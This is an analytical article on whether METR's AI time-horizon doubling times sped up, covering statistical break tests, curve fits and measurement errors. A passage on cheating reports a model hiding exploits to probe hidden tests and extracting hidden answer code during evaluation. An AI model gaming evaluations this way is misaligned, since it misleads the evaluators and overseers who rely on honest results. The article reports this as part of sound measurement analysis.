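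His figure for 2025 matches the single step from o1 in December 2024, at 39 minutes, to GPT-5, at 137 minutes. That is 1.8 doublings in 245 days, or one every 135 days. His 185 days for 2024 is close to the 180 from the step between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1. Kwa and colleagues got 104 days and then 143 by fitting lines to the 2024 models alone. The 2024 figures differ largely because some calculations start before the plateau and others at the end of it.

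GPT-5's results looked unremarkable when they appeared. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, listed 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which implies a doubling time of 197 days. The 80% horizon had risen from 20 minutes to 25, which implies a doubling time of nearly a year. One reply took the 80% figure as strong evidence against forecasts in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

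GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called it an "on-trend improvement". A LessWrong commenter then argued that the frontier had doubled every four months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 and had since returned to doubling every seven months. METR's figures imply a slower doubling time since o3, about eight months. The commenter was responding to an informal poll of METR staff, whose answers implied a median horizon a little above 20 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching that horizon from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would require a doubling about every 140 days.

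Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR published Opus 4.5's time horizon in December. The doubling time since April was about four and a half months when measured from o3 to Opus 4.5 rather than to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The return to seven months depended on which of the two models was the endpoint.

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that took the January 2026 release as confirmation of the speedup, gives two doubling times in a footnote: three months for 2025 models alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 models together. Those look like METR's fits of 89 and 131 days, but these fits start in 2024 and 2023, respectively. A line through only the four printed 2025 values gives a doubling time of 120 days, so time horizons did not grow fastest among the newest models alone.

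"Confirmation" is also too strong because TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, and all 14 of its models already had TH1 estimates. Some important values did change. The step from o3 to GPT-5, which had implied a 197-day doubling time in August, now implied 137 days. But TH1.1 added no new models, and each of its recent fits used fewer frontier models than TH1's had.

Under the same post, one commenter thought the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, climbed rapidly, then returned after o3 to the earlier slope at a higher level, which is close to Greenblatt's one-time bump. Another saw no clear slowdown in the 50% horizons and wanted a few more data points before judging the trend. METR has kept measuring since, but by November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

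## Statistical tests for a change of pace

A formal test for a change of pace fits both a straight line and a bent one to the record, then checks whether the bend reduces the error by more than its added flexibility alone would. Changing the start date of a fit or leaving out a model changes the estimated doubling time, but doesn't show which line describes the record better.

### Lines, bends and jumps

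Let t be a model's release date and y the logarithm of its time horizon, or its score on some other scale. The usual candidates are:

- one line: y = a + bt
- a bend at date τ: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)
- a jump at date τ: y = a + bt before τ, and y = a + bt + c from τ onwards
- separate lines for two groups of models, each with its own a and b
- a smooth curve, such as y = a + bt + ct²

If recent models only scatter around the old trend, a single line should fit the data as well as any alternative. A change in slope would bend the trend, a shift in level would make it jump, and fitting separate lines allows for both.

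A curve with more parameters can always get closer to the points, so the size of the error can't decide the matter. Two common scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), add a penalty for each parameter. With n points, k parameters and RSS as the sum of squared errors,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

and the curve with the lower score wins. The alternative is cross-validation, in which the analyst fits each curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest. When the purpose is forecasting, the rest should be the later part.

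Epoch AI applied the penalties to its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. From December 2021 to December 2025, 17 models set a new record on the index. The researchers fitted a bend at each of 5,000 candidate dates and kept the best-fitting one, 8 April 2024. The fitted line rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

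The bend cuts the sum of squared errors from 237 to 138, which lowers the first term of both AIC and BIC by 17 × ln(237/138) = 9.2. Its two extra parameters, the new slope and the date, add 4 points to AIC and 5.7 to BIC. The bend therefore scores better by 5.2 points on AIC and about 3.5 on BIC. An AIC gap of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1. But AIC favours complicated curves too much when there are few points, so statisticians usually add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With 17 points, the correction reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1.

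### Searching for the date

These scores also count the break date as an ordinary parameter, but searching for the best date gives the model more freedom than that. If the true trend is straight, testing one date chosen in advance at the 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time, while testing ten independent dates and reporting the best gives one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so 5,000 candidate dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but the best of them still looks more significant than it should.

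Epoch AI resampled its 17 frontier data points 2,000 times, and a trend with a bend scored better than a single line on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. Because every resample came from the same 17 points, this test shows how much the bend depends on particular points. It can't show how often a straight trend would produce an equally good bend by chance.

To learn how often a search for accelerations gives false alarms, one has to simulate straight trends and run the search on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this, and also sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fitted to 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. Its search fits a single bend to the frontier models and flags an acceleration if the slope after the bend is more than a chosen multiple of the slope before. When the simulated pace doubled,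 with moderate noise, the search flagged the change within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it still flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the search caught every real acceleration, a flag would multiply the odds of a real one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The paper recommends using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

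In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below their threshold of 2, so their test did not flag an acceleration. They also fitted a conversion from their units to METR's time horizons, which turns the two slopes into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's old and new figures. But the conversion ties the average pace to METR's data, so only the ratio between the two slopes is new evidence.

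The April dates from the two analyses also count as one finding, because ECI is Epoch AI's maintained version of the same index and covers many of the same models.

### Why the break comes before o1

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the bend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend's date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before that release. Taken literally, the result means that reasoning models did not start the speedup.

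The estimated date of the change shouldn't be taken literally, because the fitted curve has to be continuous. If scores jump at some date, a continuous curve can only approximate the jump by starting to rise before it. ECI scores did rise abruptly after the first reasoning models, by 5.9 points in the 96 days between o1-mini and o1. But some of the earlier rise is real. The frontier gained less than one point in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, a plateau much like the one in METR's series, and then Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model without reasoning training, added four points in May 2024.

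Epoch AI compared the bent trend line only with a single straight line. The next table adds three least-squares fits to the same 17 scores, each with the change fixed at o1-mini's release.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Bend, date found by search (April 2024) | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Bend in September 2024 | 3 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 9.1, then 16.8 |
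| Jump of 7.1 points in September 2024 | 3 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 8.8 throughout |
| Separate lines before and after September 2024 | 4 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 8.3, then 13.5 |

Each of the four alternatives beats the single line by between 3.4 and 5.8 points, and the differences among the four are smaller. The ECI data are therefore moderate evidence that something changed in 2024, but almost no evidence about what kind of change it was. A one-off jump followed by growth at the old pace fits about as well as a lasting doubling of the pace. The comparison slightly favors the curves with a fixed date, since nobody would have picked September 2024 without knowing that reasoning models did well.

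### Epoch AI's forecasting contest

Epoch AI's report of April 2026, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, is the most thorough test so far, and it judges curves by how well they predict later models. It uses four measures of capability:

- ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1, in logarithms
- a mathematics index, built from the questions in several maths benchmarks
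- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The last column gives what each curve would mean for METR's horizons.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump, a new doubling time, or both |
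| Piecewise linear | a single line or a line with one break, whichever has the better BIC | a new doubling time from an estimated date |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | growth that speeds up more and more gently |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | growth that speeds up at a steady rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | growth that speeds up, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | double-exponential growth |
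| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | an infinite horizon at a finite date |

They scored the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, they fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured its error on the later ones. They then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated this until no models were left. The first cutoff was June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave every curve at least four or five initial points. They computed errors for the next model and for all models released within three, six, nine and twelve months. They chose the six-month error as the main criterion before comparing the curves.

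The choice of models can also affect the outcome, so the researchers prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only models that set a record on release, as METR does. Another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing a straight line between successive records. Interpolation guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster gains in capability. The researchers also dropped single models or blocks of days to see whether the winning curve changed, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials.

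Across ECI, the maths index and METR's horizons, fitting a separate trend to the reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. These models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. All four ways of preparing the data led to the same broad conclusions. But for any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate.

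Cross-validation gives better evidence than a break search, since a curve fitted to noise in old models will usually predict new ones badly. But the six-month windows overlap, so the same few models count many times. The reasoning line needs at least two reasoning models before it has a slope, so its advantage comes entirely from forecasts made after late 2024. Cross-validation also keeps later models out of the fit but not out of the choice of curves, and the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose which curves to test. The measures overlap too, since they score many of the same models and ECI includes both WeirdML and FrontierMath, one of the maths benchmarks.

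Epoch AI's jump and steeper slope summarize several measures. The data published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up* allow a rough version of the same split for METR's horizons alone, with separate trend lines for models with and without reasoning training. The data include TH1 horizons for the 13 frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The line through the five models without reasoning training gives a doubling time of 258 days, and the line through the eight reasoning models gives 136 days, so growth was 1.9 times as fast. The jump is small, with the reasoning line only about 20% above the other in September 2024. In October, the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had a longer horizon than o1-preview's 22 minutes.

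On these 13 points, two separate lines fit better than one line by 6.2 AIC points, or 2.4 after the small-sample correction. A jump with no change of slope has a worse AIC than one line. METR's series therefore looks more like a slope change than ECI does. The older line is the weak part of this evidence, because it rests on five models and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 139 days to about five years. The short end is close to the reasoning models' 136 days. TH1.1 would probably reduce the difference between the two slopes, because its lower horizons for the two versions of GPT-4 make the older line steeper.

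### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. Epoch also warns that the data cover only about a year of models before the reasoning era, too little to reliably detect a change of pace.

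The benchmark's creator converted its results into time horizons based on how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the horizon doubles roughly every five months, from 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The creator notes how well a single curve fits the data, which cover a much shorter period than METR's.

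The individual horizons seem to show a level shift that the single curve smooths over, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and then growth no faster than before. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the horizon doubled every 5.3 months. Over the next three months it more than tripled, from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.2 hours for o1-preview, and the 95% intervals of those two models do not overlap. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled every 6.5 months. The jump is better supported than the comparison of the two growth rates, which is rough because the first rate depends on GPT-4, whose interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes.

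Later ECI data are consistent with a lasting difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, at least on that index. Epoch AI has since reported that the frontier advanced linearly at 14 points a year after September 2024, while models without reasoning training advanced at 6 points a year. By then companies were putting their strongest efforts into reasoning models, so the slower rate does not show how fast the frontier would have advanced without them.

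### Other curves that fit

Even on TH1.1 alone, the shape of recent growth is uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI agent's ability, with four possible paths for ability over time. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off scored almost equally on leave-one-out cross-validation. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss considers that interval too narrow because the model treats the human task times as known.

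Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The 50% horizon reaches one month of work in September 2028 on the straight line and in November 2027 on the quadratic. On the curve that levels off, it almost never reaches one month.

When Moss added the older TH1 models, a visible kink appeared around the start of the TH1.1 data, which a single smooth trend did not fit well. Moss did not fit a line with a break, though he wrote that one with a break near o1 would visually fit METR's original charts better than a straight line. A commenter from METR expected a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend to fit best over the whole period since 2019. Growth within the TH1.1 period is fast and nearly straight, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing that period with the years before it, where the data are thinnest.

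### Two stacked S-curves

The smooth curves Epoch AI compared all bend upwards or stay straight, so none could have detected a coming plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose such a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons METR measured for 15 frontier models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection, where it is steepest, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection far in the future.

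Their fuller model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d the release date, b the progress of base models and r the progress of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Both b and r follow S-curves, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from base models were running out when reasoning arrived, and reasoning has kept growth going for a while, but growth will continue only if another breakthrough of similar size follows. Under the readings set out earlier, reasoning is a level shift spread over two or three years, which looks like a slope change while it lasts.

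Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and then more slowly, until the last one flattens. This explains how a series of technologies can look like steady progress even though each one is exhausted. It does not explain a speedup. The logarithm of an S-curve always bends downwards, and so does a sum of such logarithms, so doubling times in the simplified model can only get longer. The fitted model can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula allows the contribution from reasoning to start from nothing and accelerate.

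The paper compares its curves by their average squared error on the same models used to fit them:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two stacked S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Stacked model with flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Stacked model with two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

This is a weak test, and Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair. Their stacked model has more parameters than METR's line, and the models are fitted differently. METR minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve minimises error in minutes, and the stacked models maximise the probability of the passes and failures on individual tasks. In the last row, the stacked model with two exponentials has an error eight times larger than that of METR's line, although it ought to fit at least as well because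 it reduces to a single exponential when γ₂ is zero.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives almost no weight to early models. Every model up to GPT-4o has a horizon under ten minutes, so a curve can miss all of them by a factor of two and barely increase its error. The comparison therefore depends mostly on about eight models released since mid-2024, for which typical errors of 5 and 18 minutes are hard to distinguish. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 75 to 348 minutes.

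Later estimates exceed the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, here June 2025. METR's horizons for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that date, were 91 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper's list, had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be below the ceiling, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher still. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to Claude Mythos in May 2026, also see an exponential rise.

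The stacked model is harder to refute, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then diverges from it quickly. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection, which the reasoning factor reaches in June 2026. The base factor has already passed its own inflection, so after June 2026 each factor can grow by less than a factor of two, and the time horizon by less than a factor of four. An exponential with a four-month doubling time would grow fourfold in eight months, and one with a seven-month doubling time would do so in fourteen.

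The evidence since July points against a plateau but does not settle the question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's new chart of November 2026 shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. That chart includes much longer tasks than the older suites did, so its horizons are not a direct continuation of the series that Ge and colleagues fitted. The errors are also large enough that a plateau beginning in mid-2026 would be hard to detect after a few months.

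The strongest contrary result comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which uses ECI to estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the period since October 2025 falls before the stacked model predicts any flattening, so the result is stronger evidence against a slowdown already under way than against a future one. It has also reopened the dispute over whether the pace changed or capabilities rose in a single step. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

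## Whether task choice and scoring could produce the speedup

The statistical tests assume METR's time horizons are correct, so they can't detect mistakes in the human task times or in the scoring of the agents. Many possible mistakes would change the horizons a lot, but only some would change the doubling time, and fewer still would make recent progress look faster than earlier progress.

### Which errors change the slope

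If every task really takes people c times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is multiplied by c, and the doubling time stays the same.

Several of METR's conventions have roughly this effect. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's paper, lists some of them in a note METR (2026) published in January. Averaging the human attempts with an arithmetic mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%. Treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would lengthen them further, and timing the best engineers at AI companies would shorten them.

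An error that stretches the scale is different. If

log(true time) = k × log(recorded time) + constant

then the logarithm of the horizon really grows k times as fast as METR measured, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by k. With k = 0.8, a task recorded as ten times longer than another is really about 6.3 times longer, and a doubling time of four months becomes five.

A stretch across the whole range still can't create an acceleration, because it would also lengthen the old doubling time from seven months to 8.75. To make only the recent pace look too fast, the error has to be larger for long tasks, where the recent models' horizons lie. It would also have to be large. For the true doubling time since 2023 to be 207 days instead of the 131 measured on TH1.1, k would have to be 0.63 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5's real horizon would then be about an hour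 instead of more than five, and METR would have to be overstating the length of five-hour tasks about fivefold relative to tasks of a few minutes.

Errors unrelated to the human times can also grow with release date. If newer models cheat more often, or have trained on more tasks like METR's, METR will overestimate their horizons even if it timed every task perfectly.

### The change of suite

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 stretched the scale in this way, and it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell, and GPT-4o's fell by 46%. The estimates for all five 2025 models with published values on both suites rose, by between 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 55% for GPT-5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these eight pairs of estimates has a slope of 1.27. Dividing 165 days by 1.27 gives 130, so the stretch accounts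 for almost all of the change.

It is hard to say which suite is more accurate. METR considers TH1.1 an improvement but acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a suite that someone else built from scratch might change the estimated doubling time by more than a fifth, in either direction.

Some of the shift may come from the software that runs the agents. On the old TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect. The doubling time between those two models is 113 days on TH1 under Vivaria, 102 days on TH1 under Inspect and 93 days on the new TH1.1 tasks under Inspect, so by this count the software accounts for about half of the 20-day drop. But METR found hardly any difference between Vivaria and Inspect on TH1.1, so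 GPT-4o's lower horizon under Inspect on TH1 is probably partly noise.

The horizons of the earliest models also matter, because they affect the earlier doubling time. Kwa argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, since the long-run slope is similar either way. That is reasonable for a forecast, but the doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 175 days with the 0.5-second horizon and 221 days with the 3-second one. The speedup to 131 days looks considerably smaller against the 175-day baseline.

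### How long the longest tasks take

METR had to estimate the human times for 26 of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks, and such estimates can be badly wrong. For example, the LessWrong post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of its author's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Alexander Barry of METR measured this noise for its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. He compared repeated human attempts at the same task, and compared estimated task lengths with human times that METR collected later. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

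If these errors are random, they have little effect on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that adding random noise to the human times hardly changed their results, and the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, far more than errors of three or four times. But Kwa reports an objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, since most of the longer tasks have no human times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

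The published TH1.1 values give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If the true horizons of all four 2025 frontier models were half what METR estimated, the doubling time would be 159 days. To bring it back to 207 days, METR would have to have overestimated all four by more than a factor of four.

METR's time estimates are also likely to be too high for its longest tasks. If several tasks really need ten hours, those that METR estimates at four hours join the many tasks in the middle of the suite, while those it estimates at 25 hours become its longest tasks. The longest recorded times are therefore disproportionately overestimates, and models that pass those tasks are assigned horizons that are too long. This error could produce a false acceleration.

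Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, known as SIMEX, adds even more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to no noise at all. The fitted relationship is

horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already there. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this turns an observed 11 hours 59 minutes into 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%. The extrapolation is shaky, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere between zero and 60%.

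But the correction made no substantial difference for models released before Claude Opus 4.5. The fits behind the four-month figure end with that model, so noisy task lengths probably explain little of the speedup up to then. They could explain a good part of any further acceleration that people inferred from Claude Opus 4.6.

The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 also supports this. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, and the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but it would not change the slope because it applies to every task. An AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

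ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. Such a bias would probably make the speedup look smaller than it was, because the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short and the latest models' true horizons would be longer than METR's estimates. If the people timed on five-hour tasks were one and a half times as fast as those timed on the shortest tasks, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 120 days instead of 131. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which could have the same effect because the people who finish a hard task are likely to be more able.

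### Curves, penalties and public tasks

METR published its January doubling times before it found the regularisation mistake, so they include its effect. The regularisation penalty made every fitted curve too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. This also widened the gap between them, making the doubling times slightly too short. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking 20% off the horizons of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 changes the doubling time since 2023 from 131 to 136 days, and the one since 2024 from 90 to 96 days.

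The choice of curve has a larger effect on the newest models. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but real agents occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. Because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

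The table gives the effect of four changes to the analysis on the 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | up to 35% lower | generally smaller changes |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower | mostly within 5–10%, up or down |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | similar for recent models, less for older ones |
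| SIMEX noise correction | 36% lower | little change before Claude Opus 4.5 |

The result for private tasks depends on very few tasks. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including all five RE-Bench research problems. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at four of the five, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% on the same four. Those problems account for most of the 40% difference, so four tasks out of 228 can move a horizon by several hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since the model is unusually good at optimisation problems.

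The corrections overlap, so their percentages can't be added. Barry combined private tasks with the noise correction, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the headline figure implies a doubling every 97 days, and the reduced figure a doubling every 143 days. Measured from o3, the reduced figure implies a doubling every 210 days, which is the old pace. o3's horizon was high for its date, which makes later growth look slower, but the evidence for fast growth after o3 still depends heavily on analysis choices.

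The estimate of growth since 2023 as a whole is more robust. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a web page by the pseudonymous guyko81, replaces METR's formula with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. The doubling time across 18 frontier models was still about four months. Nguyen and Fithian fitted flexible curves that change the horizons of GPT-4-era models but nearly match a logistic fit for the strongest models. Both analyses use METR's human task times, so neither can detect errors in them.

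Moss calculates in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length makes the 80% horizons about ten times too long but hardly alters their trend.

### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, and how those runs are scored is now a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

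METR normally counts a detected cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon under two other rules. The last column gives the doubling time each result implies, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and ending on the date of METR's post.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 198 days |
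| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 57 days |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | under 38 days |

The same runs are compatible with both the old seven-month pace and a doubling every few weeks, depending on how cheating is scored. Counting cheating attempts as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

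METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions at their request.

Cheating at this rate would distort a trend line that includes the 2026 models, but the fits behind the four-month claim stop in 2025. Cheating that METR failed to notice could still have distorted those fits. TH1.1 offers a check on this, because METR removed or repaired tasks that were easy to exploit. If undetected exploits had inflated the 2025 models' scores, their horizons would probably have fallen on the new suite, but they rose. The check is weak because METR added 73 other tasks at the same time.

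### The critics' objections

In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin focuses on the engineers whose times METR used to measure task length. METR recruited about 140 of them, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and used 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, or around three per task. Witkin argues that such a small sample from one social network can't represent software engineers in general. This is a fair objection to reading "two hours" as a typical programmer's time, but it affects the slope only if the group's speed relative to other engineers changes with task length.

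Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. Someone on $75 an hour, doing a task that takes the group four hours on average, would earn a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for being fastest. Finishing an hour sooner would lose them $75 in wages but might win the $300. If slow work were still common, and more common on long tasks, the longest times would be too long and part of the speedup would be false, but nobody has tested this.

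His point about contamination bears more directly on the slope. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in TH1, 11 had public solutions and 10 more had public tasks. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on this material, so contamination could inflate their horizons more. The best available answer is METR's private-task comparison, in which leaving out the tasks it had published changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10% in either direction, although some of the remaining tasks may resemble public material.

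Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Kwa concedes that developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task a program can grade, and that METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overestimating models' real-world performance. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of the tasks between one and four hours are public, so a company could train towards them even by accident. This kind of overestimate would begin with the reasoning models in late 2024, so it would coincide with the reported speedup, and refitting METR's data could not remove it.

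In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis object to the graph's vertical axis. They argue that one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds for people and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 could pass half of each. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then depend on which tasks METR happened to collect. In principle this could change the slope too, because a different set of short tasks could move GPT-4's horizon and leave Claude Opus 4.5's where it is. The change to TH1.1 did that, but it moved the horizons of GPT-4's two versions by at most a factor of about 2.4, far less than the fortyfold range between the two sets in the example. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well across most of METR's suite.

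Marcus later objected to the 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, when METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos. He points out that passing half the time is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. The 80% horizons are much shorter but have grown at nearly the same rate, so the objection mostly concerns the length of the horizons. The similar growth rates are less reassuring than they look, because both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. Kwa warns against treating them as independent estimates.

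Using a success threshold that varies with task length can greatly change the measured doubling time. A LessWrong post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But this measure is bound to speed up as models approach human reliability, because the task length at which the two success curves cross grows without limit. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the underlying pace changed.

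The other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning the features that make real work untidy, and Witkin notes that no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks that should have been the headline result. Using only the messier tasks would have given much shorter horizons, but it would have changed the doubling time only if models had improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

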